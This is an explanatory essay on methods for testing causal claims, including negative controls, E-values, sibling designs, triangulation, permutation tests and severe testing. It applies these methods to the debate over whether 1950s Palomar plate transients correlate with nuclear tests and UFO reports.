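Passing a control is less informative than failing one, because the bias may affect the control much less than it affects the outcome being studied. Among the Ethiopian mothers, four extra years of schooling made health workers seem to raise vaccination by 12 percentage points, 3 for each year. Suppose an analyst with no record of schooling uses radio ownership, which health workers don't affect, as the outcome instead. If each year of schooling also raises radio ownership by 3 points, the control will show a false effect of 12 points. With 1,000 mothers the standard error is about 3 points, so the analyst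 will detect the problem about 98% of the time. But if each year of schooling raises radio ownership by only half a point, the false effect is 2 points, and the analyst will miss it nine times in ten, even though the estimate for vaccination is still 12 points too high.

A negative control is reassuring only to the extent that it shares the confounding of the main analysis, and nobody can verify this from the data. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% did not specify which kind of bias the control was meant to detect. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will count as passing, and warn that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that hide a real effect, such as misclassified exposures.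 A positive control, a known effect that the method should find, can be better at detecting such errors.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that two biases can cancel out in the control but not in the main analysis. They can also cancel out in the main analysis but not in the control, so a failed control doesn't prove that the main result is wrong. A control can also fail because the claim is true. For example, an analyst might use the vaccinations that an older sibling received before the birth, since the health worker at that birth could not have affected them. But mothers who have a health worker at one birth probably had one at the previous birth. If health workers increase vaccination, the older siblings will also be vaccinated more often, and the control will fail.

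A researcher cannot simply subtract the false effect found with a negative control from the main result, because the two biases may differ in size and even direction. Calibrating p-values against many controls avoids relying on a single control, but it works only if the controls' biases are representative of the bias in the main result.

The best controls are designed to test a particular rival explanation. A man's risk of dying is higher after his wife dies, perhaps because of grief or because people marry partners whose health is like their own. Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen, in *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily in Dyadic Peer Effect Analysis*, describe how Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis used ex-wives to separate the two explanations. A current wife's death significantly raised a man's risk of dying, but an ex-wife's death did not. This is evidence against partner choice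 as the explanation, but weaker evidence against a shared diet or a damp house, because a man no longer shares those with his ex-wife.

Liu and Tchetgen Tchetgen propose a control for the spread of obesity as well. They use the friend's weight at the later examination, which can't have affected the person's weight measured at the same time. But a restaurant that opened between the two examinations could affect both weights, so the method is valid only if nothing like that happened.

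### How strong would a confounder have to be?

When there is no good control, a researcher can calculate how much confounding it would take to produce the result. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value for this purpose. It builds on Cornfield's reply to Fisher. Suppose a confounder is *A* times as common among exposed people as among others, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by *B*. The largest risk ratio (RR) that it can produce by itself is:

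*A* × *B* / (*A* + *B* − 1)

The E-value is the answer when *A* and *B* are equal. Setting both to *E* gives *E*² / (2*E* − 1) = RR, and solving for *E* gives:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A confounder that is 2.4 times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk by 2.4 could explain the whole association. A confounder with ratios of 2 and 3 could also explain it, but one with both ratios below 2.4 could not. For the ninefold risk of lung cancer among smokers, the E-value is 17.5.

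The same formula applies to odds ratios if the outcome is rare. For common outcomes, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. The odds ratio of 1.62 for acne among friends then becomes a risk ratio of about 1.27, with an E-value of 1.9.

John Ioannidis and other critics object that the E-value contains no new information, because it depends only on the risk ratio. Whether 2.4 is reassuring depends on which confounders the study left out. A confounder that strong may be hard to imagine in a study of two similar drugs, but a study of diet may have several. Three weaker, independent confounders, each with ratios of only about 1.6, could also produce a risk ratio of 1.5 together if their effects multiplied. The E-value covers only confounding, so a leading questionnaire or a skewed sample could produce the association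 whatever the E-value is.

The E-value can also make a result look more fragile than it is. A confounder with ratios of 2.4 produces a risk ratio of 1.5 only if every exposed person and 42% of unexposed people have it. If 12% of exposed people and 5% of unexposed people have it, it produces a risk ratio of only about 1.09. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* shows more generally that there may be no confounder that can reach the limits behind the E-value.

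Some of this criticism is about careless use of E-values. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name the confounders they have in mind and compare the E-value with the known strength of those or similar variables. It also recommends reporting an E-value for the confidence limit nearest to no effect. For the association between antidepressant use in pregnancy and autism, the risk ratio of 1.59 has an E-value of 2.6, but the lower confidence limit of 1.17 has an E-value of only 1.6. The severity of the mother's illness could easily be a confounder of that strength.

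### Designs with different biases

Target trial emulation prevents errors in setting up a comparison. Researchers must specify in a protocol who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. Eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up must also occur at the same time, as in a real trial.

Sorting people into groups by what happens after follow-up begins made statins seem to protect against cancer, and the false effect can be large. If 2% of people develop a disease each year, whatever drug they take, about 18% will get it over ten years. But researchers might define "long-term users" as people who took a drug for the first five years without falling ill. This group can get the disease only in the last five years, and about 10% will. Compared with non-users followed for all ten years, they seem to have nearly half the risk,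 even though the drug is useless and there is no confounder.

The method does not remove unmeasured confounding, and it is hard to apply to exposures that a trial could not assign. Unlike a drug, for example, a grammar could not be assigned in a trial, because it belongs to a whole country. Bots and colleagues mention criticism of the method and suggest that it may be most useful for exposures that vary between individuals.

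Sibling comparisons remove confounders that are the same for a whole family, even if nobody measured them. If children whose mothers took antidepressants during pregnancy have autism more often than their unexposed siblings, the parents' income and education can't easily explain it. In the Ontario study that Greenland and Rafi discuss, the sibling comparison gave a ratio of 1.60, almost the same as before, but the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 3.74 because few families had both an exposed and an unexposed child.

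Siblings can still differ in things that matter. A woman may take antidepressants in the pregnancy when she is most ill, for example. Measurement error is also worse in sibling comparisons, because siblings tend to have similar exposures and error makes up more of the recorded difference between them. If a measure has a reliability of 0.8 and siblings' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the difference is:

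(0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A real effect will then look about 40% smaller than it is. If an association shrinks when researchers compare siblings, the cause could be confounding or this loss of reliability.

Every study design has weaknesses, so epidemiologists increasingly use triangulation, testing a claim with several designs that are likely to be wrong for different reasons. Mothers who smoke in pregnancy have lighter babies, and poverty might explain this. If it did, the father's smoking should predict the baby's weight about as well as the mother's, but its association with the baby's weight is much weaker. The difference also appears between siblings when a woman smoked in one pregnancy but not in another. In randomised trials, helping pregnant women to quit increased their babies' weight. Women may quit when their lives are improving, which could bias the sibling comparison but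 not the trials.

As with replications, the gain from using different designs depends on the studies not sharing a flaw, and the designs are rarely fully independent. For example, they may all share the weakness of relying on mothers' reports of their own smoking. Researchers also need to say beforehand which way each design is likely to be biased, or they can explain away any result that doesn't fit.

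### Random times, places and friends

A researcher can check for dependence by inventing exposures that had no effect and counting how many produce a result at least as strong as the real exposure's. If *k* out of *n* invented exposures do, the p-value is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1). For example, if nine out of 199 do, the p-value is 10/200, or 0.05.

A lecture by Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, recommends a quick version of this check: shuffle the treatment among the people and run the analysis again. The estimate should then be close to zero. Shuffling can reveal an error in the analysis, but not dependence between observations, because it destroys the resemblance between neighbours. To detect dependence, the invented exposures have to be as persistent or clustered as the real one, as Bertrand and colleagues' imaginary laws and Conley and Kelly's smooth noise were.

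A researcher can test two yearly series by sliding one along the other and moving the years that drop off the end to the beginning. Most of each trend survives, but the years no longer match. The test is weak when the record is short. Yule's 46 years of church weddings allow only 45 shifts, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/46, or about 0.02.

In a social network, researchers can keep the friendships and shuffle people's traits among the positions. Christakis and Fowler used this kind of test to show that obese people were clustered more than would be expected by chance. The test can't distinguish friends influencing each other from people choosing similar friends, since both produce clusters. Other tests based on random reassignment have the same limit. Researchers can assign imaginary laws at random, but real states pass laws for reasons that may also affect wages.

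### Future tense and saving

Another check compares the proposed cause with many arbitrary variables from the same data. Nearly everything is correlated in social data, so it is often more useful to compare a correlation with those of other variables than with zero.

In 2013 the economist Keith Chen reported that people save less if their language requires a future tense. English speakers have to say "it will rain tomorrow", while Finnish speakers can use the present tense. Chen suggested that marking the future makes it feel further away, so people care less about preparing for it. The evidence included a survey of well over 100,000 people around the world, but they spoke far fewer languages, and speakers of related languages inherit much of their culture along with their grammar.

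Chen retested the result with two linguists who doubted it. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015) ran the same regression with 192 other features of language in place of the future tense. Only two, the number of grammatical cases and the position of the word or ending that means "not", predicted saving better than the future tense did. A feature picked at random would rank in the top three of 193 only about 1.6% of the time.

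This ranking is better evidence than an ordinary p-value, because the other features come from the same related languages and the same survey. But a feature can also rank high because it is found mainly in a region where people save a lot for some other reason. The linguist Östen Dahl had pointed out that the European languages without a compulsory future tense coincide with a cluster of similar cultures. Roberts and colleagues estimated that only 15 historical changes would explain which of the 95 languages they studied now require a future tense. For this question, the survey may therefore contain closer to 15 independent observations than 100,000.

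The association survived six of the nine methods they tried, but their preferred model did not support it. That model allowed both saving and the effect of the future tense to vary by country, language family and region. In it, people whose language did not require a future tense had 1.5 times the odds of saving (p = 0.10). After a new round of the survey added 47,000 people, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and the p-value rose to 0.28. When they instead assumed that the effect was the same everywhere, the p-value was 0.0002.

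The failed tests have something in common, which counters the objection that anyone who runs nine tests will find one that fails. Roberts and colleagues raise this "anti-fishing" problem themselves. Roberts (2018) explains in *Robust, Causal, and Incremental Approaches to Investigating Linguistic Adaptation* that the association disappeared when the model used individual people's answers and accounted for their country, language family and contact between neighbouring languages all at once. The methods it survived each left out at least one of these. The estimate also shrank as the survey grew, while the estimate for having a job did not.

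Roberts and colleagues concluded that experiments would be more useful than further surveys, but experiments have so far given mixed results. *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* (2023) describes a study in a bilingual city where German-speaking children were more willing to wait for a reward than Italian-speaking ones, as Chen's theory predicts. But the two groups also differ in culture. In *Language and economic behaviour* (2025), Robertson, Roberts and colleagues cite stronger support from an experiment that assigned bilingual people to one of their two languages. Participants were more patient in the language that did not require a future tense. But at least eight experiments found no difference when researchers worded the choices themselves in the present or the future tense.

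Robertson and colleagues also measured how often people actually used the future tense. Among English speakers, those who used it more were more willing to wait for a larger reward, the opposite of what Chen predicted. They suggest that "will" makes a future reward sound certain, especially compared with "might". Their title says that future tense use "causes" this patience, but nobody assigned the speakers their habits, so confounding could explain this result too. The result still counts against Chen's explanation that using the future tense more makes people less patient.

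### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's general standard for all such checks is that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The regression for computers and wages was not a severe test, because a tool with no effect on pay would also have passed it, as the pencil did. The radio control was not a severe test either in the case where it missed the confounding nine times in ten.

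This leads to much the same standard as Bayes' rule. Mayo requires that *q*, the probability that a false claim would pass the test, be small. Under Bayes' rule, passing the test can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 1/*q*, which is 20 if false claims pass one time in 20 but only about 1.1 if they pass nine times in ten. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw would produce the result anyway, *q* is at least 0.1, however small the p-value is. Both approaches therefore treat a result from a huge sample with an obvious confounder as weak evidence, without needing a prior probability for the claim.

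Mayo and Bayesians disagree about what to conclude from a severe test. When the coin from the shop till landed heads five times in a row, the claim that it favours heads passed a fairly severe test, yet biased coins are so rare that the claim is almost certainly false. Mayo replies that the share of biased coins in circulation describes coins in general, not how well anyone has tested this one. To a Bayesian, ignoring that share discards the most useful information available. The Bayesian has the better argument when there is a reliable base rate, as there is for coins or genetic variants. But if the prior is little more than a feeling that something is absurd, Mayo's approach has the advantage of directing attention to the next test.

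Mayo and many Bayesians also disagree about whether a researcher's plans matter. Suppose a researcher analyses the data after every 100 participants and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, or after 500 participants at the latest. If there is no real effect, the researcher will still get a p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single analysis. Mayo considers such a result weaker evidence than the same data from a study whose sample size was fixed in advance. Many Bayesians reply that only the data matter, and that the Bayes factor is the same in both cases. Mayo's view explains more directly why preregistration helps.

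Neither approach easily handles explanations that nobody has thought of. A Bayesian has to reserve some probability for them without knowing what they predict. Mayo's approach tests for one specific error at a time, so it misses any error that nobody has imagined. Arbuthnot's christening records severely tested whether boys and girls were equally likely to be born, but they didn't test his explanation that a divine plan was responsible. In 1710, nobody could have known to check for natural selection.

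## How does this apply to the claim linking 1950s sky flashes, nuclear tests and UFO reports?

Astronomers are now arguing over a claim that needs nearly all of these checks. Between 1949 and 1958, a telescope at Palomar Observatory in California photographed the sky on glass plates, exposing the red-sensitive ones for about 50 minutes each. Decades later, researchers on the VASCO project compared scans of the plates with modern surveys, looking for stars that had vanished. They found none, but they found more than 100,000 star-like points that each appear on one plate and on no other image. The disputed plates predate Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, launched in October 1957.

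In *Transients in the Palomar Observatory Sky Survey (POSS-I)*, Bruehl and Villarroel (2025) reported that these points were more common within a day of atmospheric nuclear tests, and more numerous on days with more UFO reports. Attention has gone to the explanation that some points are sunlight reflecting off artificial objects in orbit, and that nuclear weapons somehow attract these objects. Bruehl and Villarroel call their hypotheses speculative and say that the associations need not be causal.

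That explanation is right only if the points on the plates are flashes of light rather than flaws, the light comes from artificial objects in orbit, and nuclear tests affect when those objects appear. An association with test dates could be real even if every point were a flaw.

### Days without photographs

Bruehl and Villarroel listed all 2,718 days from 19 November 1949 to 28 April 1957. Nuclear powers held above-ground tests on 124 of them. Points appeared on 15.6% of days within a day of a test and on 10.8% of other days, a relative risk of 1.45 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.90, p = 0.008). The researchers chose this three-day window before seeing the data on the points, so the result did not influence their choice.

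But the telescope took plates on only 368 of those days, and the original analysis counted the rest as days without points. Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, removed those days. They also removed 56 nights on which the telescope photographed only the southern sky, because the catalogue leaves those plates out. The catalogue has points on 310 of the remaining 312 nights. So whether a day had any points depended almost entirely on whether the telescope photographed the northern sky.

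The telescope was doing so more often near nuclear tests, by a factor of 1.35 (p = 0.03). Watters and colleagues did not have the catalogue that Bruehl and Villarroel used, so they worked with a stricter public one of 5,399 points. Counting all days, it gives the same relative risk of 1.45, which splits into two parts:

1.45 = 1.35 × 1.07

The factor of 1.35 reflects the overlap between the two schedules. Observing nights near a test were also 1.07 times as likely to have a point as other observing nights (98.1% against 91.5%). In the original catalogue, which has points on all but two nights, this second factor can hardly exceed 1.01.

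Watters and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be seasonal, since both astronomers and bomb testers wanted clear skies and little wind. It could also be a coincidence. Either way, the overlap accounts for most of the association, even if the flashes had nothing to do with the bombs.

An overlap of schedules may also explain two other details. Points were somewhat more common two days before a test (relative risk 1.22) and one day before (1.30), although neither result is significant. A test could not cause points that appeared before it, but an overlap of schedules could make them more common on those days. Bruehl and Villarroel also note that no points fell near a test after 17 March 1956, despite 38 more tests, and compare this with an earlier drop in UFO reports at nuclear plants. Nearly every relevant night has points, so the telescope probably took no relevant plates near those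 later tests.

The remaining factor of 1.07 is hard to interpret because its p-value is 0.1, yet its 95% interval, from 1.02 to 1.13, excludes 1. The two results conflict because they depend on very few nights. In the stricter catalogue, only one night near a test had no points, while about four would be expected by chance.

### Which nights count?

Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, repeated the test using only nights with a recorded Palomar plate, and concluded that the original results stand. The three analyses compare as follows:

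| Analysis | What it counts | Points near a test | Points at other times | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruehl and Villarroel | All 2,718 days | 15.6% | 10.8% | 0.008 |
| Watters and colleagues, stricter catalogue | 312 nights with relevant plates | 98.1% | 91.5% | 0.1 |
| Villarroel and colleagues | 370 nights with any plate | 84.2% | 72.8% | 0.046 (one-tailed) |

A one-tailed test is defensible here because the hypothesis was always that nuclear tests bring more points. But the original paper used a two-tailed test, which would give a p-value above 0.05 on these 370 nights.

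A bigger problem is that the 370 nights include nights with only southern plates. The catalogue can't contain points from those nights, so they count as nights without flashes. The published percentages fit 57 nights near tests and 313 others. Watters and colleagues count 52 relevant nights near tests and 260 others, so only about five of the 58 extra nights were near a test. If every relevant night had points and no southern night did, the rates would be 91% near tests and 83% otherwise. That gap would be 8 percentage points, compared with the 11 that Villarroel and colleagues report.

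This calculation is rough, because the teams' lists of dates don't match exactly. The percentages in the reply also imply points on only about 276 nights, compared with 310 in the original paper. Some dates may have failed to match when the researchers merged the two lists.

### Points per night and UFO reports

Villarroel and colleagues have a better argument about the number of points. If observing nights near tests have more points than other observing nights, overlapping schedules can't explain the difference. Watters and colleagues did not examine that comparison. On the 370 nights, a test that ranks the nights by number of points gives p = 0.046, and a Poisson model gives p < 0.001.

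The southern nights also affect the ranking test, since they enter it as zeros. The Poisson model has a worse problem because it treats the points as independent events, which means the variance of the nightly count should equal its mean. Over the original 2,718 days, the mean was about 40 and the variance was 28,939. Points come in bunches, and 4,528 of them, 4% of the catalogue, fall on a single date. The number also depends on how many plates astronomers took that night and on the plates' condition. A fairer test would compare points per plate, using only relevant nights.

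The correlation between points and UFO reports was 0.138 on the 310 nights with points (p = 0.015), and 0.13 on the 370 nights in the reply (p = 0.011). Either correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the nights are independent, but UFO reports come in waves, such as the one over Washington in July 1952. The correlation of 0.138 would not be significant if the 310 nights carried less information than about 200 independent nights. Season and weather could also affect both how often people see things in the sky and how many plates astronomers take. Watters and colleagues do not address the UFO reports, so critics have tested this claim less than the one about nuclear tests.

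Other researchers have found more correlations in the same catalogue. For example, *Geomagnetic storm suppression of photographic plate transient detections in the POSS-I archive*, a 2026 paper, links the points to disturbances of the earth's magnetic field. These correlations come from the same nights and plates, so flaws in those data can affect them too.

### Repeating the analysis

Doherty (2026), in *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit*, wrote new code and again found a relative risk of 1.45, with a p-value of 0.011. A standard correction for small samples accounts for the small difference from the original p-value of 0.008. Doherty attributes the difference to how the two analyses treated some dates, but the four counts behind the two p-values are identical.

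That replication shows that Bruehl and Villarroel calculated correctly. It can't reveal a mistake in what they counted, because Doherty used their data and all 2,718 days. Doherty also shuffled the test labels among the days 10,000 times, and only 0.6% of the shuffles gave a relative risk as high as the real one. Shuffling blocks of 30 to 90 days, which keeps neighbouring days together, gave p-values from 0.034 to 0.053. These results make pure coincidence less likely, but an overlap between observing nights and test dates could also produce them. Shuffling labels only among relevant observing nights would remove the effect of that overlap.

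Doherty's regression adjusts for moonlight, rain and cloud, using weather records from San Diego, about 100 km away. It estimates that days near tests had 1.80 times as many points as other days, with an interval from 1.60 to 2.03. That interval is much too narrow because it corresponds to a variance of about 1,600 in the daily counts, when the actual variance is 28,939. Allowing for the actual variance widens the interval to roughly 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also still includes the days without photographs.

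When Doherty left out points in the earth's shadow, the ratio rose from 1.80 to 3.98. Doherty considers this the most physically informative result of the regression, while warning that the analysis was not planned in advance. But only 499 of the 107,875 points were in shadow. In a simple comparison of averages, removing them could raise a ratio of 1.80 to no more than about 1.81, so something else must differ between the two regressions.

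Doherty then joined the original researchers in training a program on 250 pairs of images that an expert had sorted by eye into real flashes and plate defects (Bruehl, Doherty and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning Supports Existence of Previously Unrecognized Transient Astronomical Phenomena*). The program agreed with the expert on 71% of the images in each group. The points it rated most likely to be real were the most likely to fall near a nuclear test (p < 0.0001).

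This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the program learned what an expert thinks a flash looks like, and nobody knows whether the expert was right. Even if the expert was right, many defects would get through. If a third of the points are real, as Villarroel and colleagues estimate, only about 55% of the points that the program accepts would be real.

### Light or flaws in the plates?

Flaws in photographic emulsion can look like stars. Watters and colleagues describe laboratory experiments from 1987 in which researchers exposed plates to diffuse light, without a telescope. An area the size of a Palomar plate had about 83 faults that were hard to tell from stars, and these faults were more common towards the edges. The points in the two public catalogues are also concentrated towards the edges and corners, while objects that appear on both red and blue plates are not.

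Astronomers had met this problem before. From the 1970s to the 1990s, they searched old photographic plates for flashes of light from gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, violent explosions in space. Even after inspecting the ten best candidates under a microscope, they could neither prove nor rule out that the flashes were real.

Villarroel and colleagues accept that up to two thirds of their points may be false, but reply that physicists routinely find real signals in noisy data, and that noise matters only if it is related to what researchers are testing. That principle is correct, but the points cluster on particular plates, and each plate was taken on a particular night, so flaws can be related to dates even if the nuclear tests had no effect. Watters and colleagues also object that the argument is circular, because it uses the correlations as evidence that the points are real flashes,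 then uses the flashes to explain the correlations.

The best-known plate, from 12 April 1950, shows nine points close together. It can't support the link with nuclear tests, because the tests in the study began in 1951. *Exploring nine simultaneously occurring transients on April 12th 1950* names contamination of the plate as a possible explanation. In *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, Yang and Villarroel (2026) report that an inspection of the original glass plate found all nine points, so the scanner did not create them. But the points have sharper edges than the stars and lie in a corner of the plate, and the person who inspected it thought emulsion defects were a reasonable explanation. Yang and Villarroel answer that a flash lasting under a second would also look sharper than a star, whose image blurs during a long exposure. They conclude that microscopy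 can't settle which explanation is right.

The best evidence for real flashes comes from other plates. Some telescopes distort stars away from the centre of the image into small comet shapes, an effect called coma. *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (Busko, 2026) reports the same distortion in brief star-like points, as expected if their light had passed through the telescope. A few of the faults in the 1987 experiments also had comet shapes, so one distorted point is weak evidence. But flaws are much less likely to match the distortion of nearby stars repeatedly. Busko adds that the data do not establish where the light came from. Even if these flashes are real, they are not evidence that nuclear tests cause them.

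### The earth's shadow

An object that shines only by reflecting sunlight disappears when it enters the Earth's shadow. If many of the points are reflections from objects in high orbit, there should be fewer of them in the part of the sky that the shadow covers. Villarroel and colleagues report a count there 7.6 standard errors below what the plates' sky coverage would predict. Doherty found 0.46% of the points in shadow, against an expected 0.78%.

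A shortage of flashes in Earth's shadow is a better test of the orbiting-object hypothesis than the link with nuclear tests, because the hypothesis specifically predicts it. Plate flaws should be no less common inside the shadow than outside it. But points on the same plate are again not independent, and only nine of the 635 plates in Doherty's analysis overlap the shadow, so the evidence consists of a handful of plates, however many points they contain.

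Watters and colleagues measured how much this matters by moving the shadow at random. They took the shapes it makes on 11 plates, laid them over 11 randomly chosen plates, counted the points inside, and repeated this 100,000 times. In a public catalogue of about 150,000 points, the real shadow contained 649 points when 730 were expected. About half of the random placements gave a larger deficit. Roughly 30% gave a deficit of at least eight standard errors by the usual formula.

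Villarroel and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the critique for relying on the small catalogue, which has too few points to detect the deficit reliably. That objection was fair, but it does not apply to the larger catalogue. The larger catalogue is still not their original catalogue, and it consists of points near known infrared objects. Watters and colleagues also noticed that two of the most heavily shadowed plates overlap a stripe of sky where the original catalogue has few points. Villarroel and colleagues say the deficit grows stronger when they leave such stripes out. Running the random placements on the original catalogue would show how unusual the deficit is.

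### A dark-matter explanation

Zhitnitsky (2026), in *Mysterious Transients in the Palomar Observatory Sky Survey (POSS-1)*, proposes that the flashes come from dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. In this theory, some dark matter consists of tiny, extremely dense lumps of antimatter weighing about 16 grams each. When a lump enters strongly ionised air, a fragment can break off in a burst of energy, which would appear as a flash. Zhitnitsky had already used the same theory to explain ball lightning.

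Zhitnitsky's proposal assumes the links with nuclear tests and UFO reports are real, so it adds no evidence for either. It does show that the links are weak evidence about the cause, since orbiting artefacts and antimatter can both account for them. Comparing the rate of flashes inside and outside the earth's shadow could distinguish the two explanations. A lump of antimatter makes its own light, so its flashes should be as common in the shadow as outside it. A real deficit in the shadow would count against antimatter and in favour of reflected sunlight.

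### What new data would decide

Two telescopes photographing the same sky at the same moment could settle whether a point is a flash. A flaw would appear in only one image, while an object in high orbit would appear in both, shifted against the stars by up to about 1.6 degrees if the telescopes were 1,000 km apart. Yang and Villarroel looked for a matching plate from a second observatory for the nine points of 1950 and for a group of three from 1952, but found none that was both simultaneous and sensitive enough. New photographs could show what such flashes look like, but they can't show what was in orbit before Sputnik, because today's sky is full of satellites and debris.

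Old plates from other observatories are therefore more useful. *Storm-Driven Suppression and Post-Storm Enhancement of Photographic Plate Transient Detections*, another 2026 paper, comes with preregistered predictions for plates from observatories in Hamburg and Potsdam, which had their own weather and schedules. To test the nuclear claim on such plates, the researchers would need to fix the list of usable nights in advance, compare points per plate, and have people judge the images without knowing the dates. If the link still appeared, Palomar's schedule could not be the reason. To allow for seasons, they could shift the nuclear test dates by whole years and check whether the link was just as strong.

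The Palomar scans also provide an easy negative control. When VASCO researchers compared two scans made from separate copies of the plates, 3,592 of 9,171 candidate points appeared on only one of them. Those faults arose during copying or scanning, after the night of the exposure. If they too are more common on plates from nights near nuclear tests, the tests can't be the cause of that excess.
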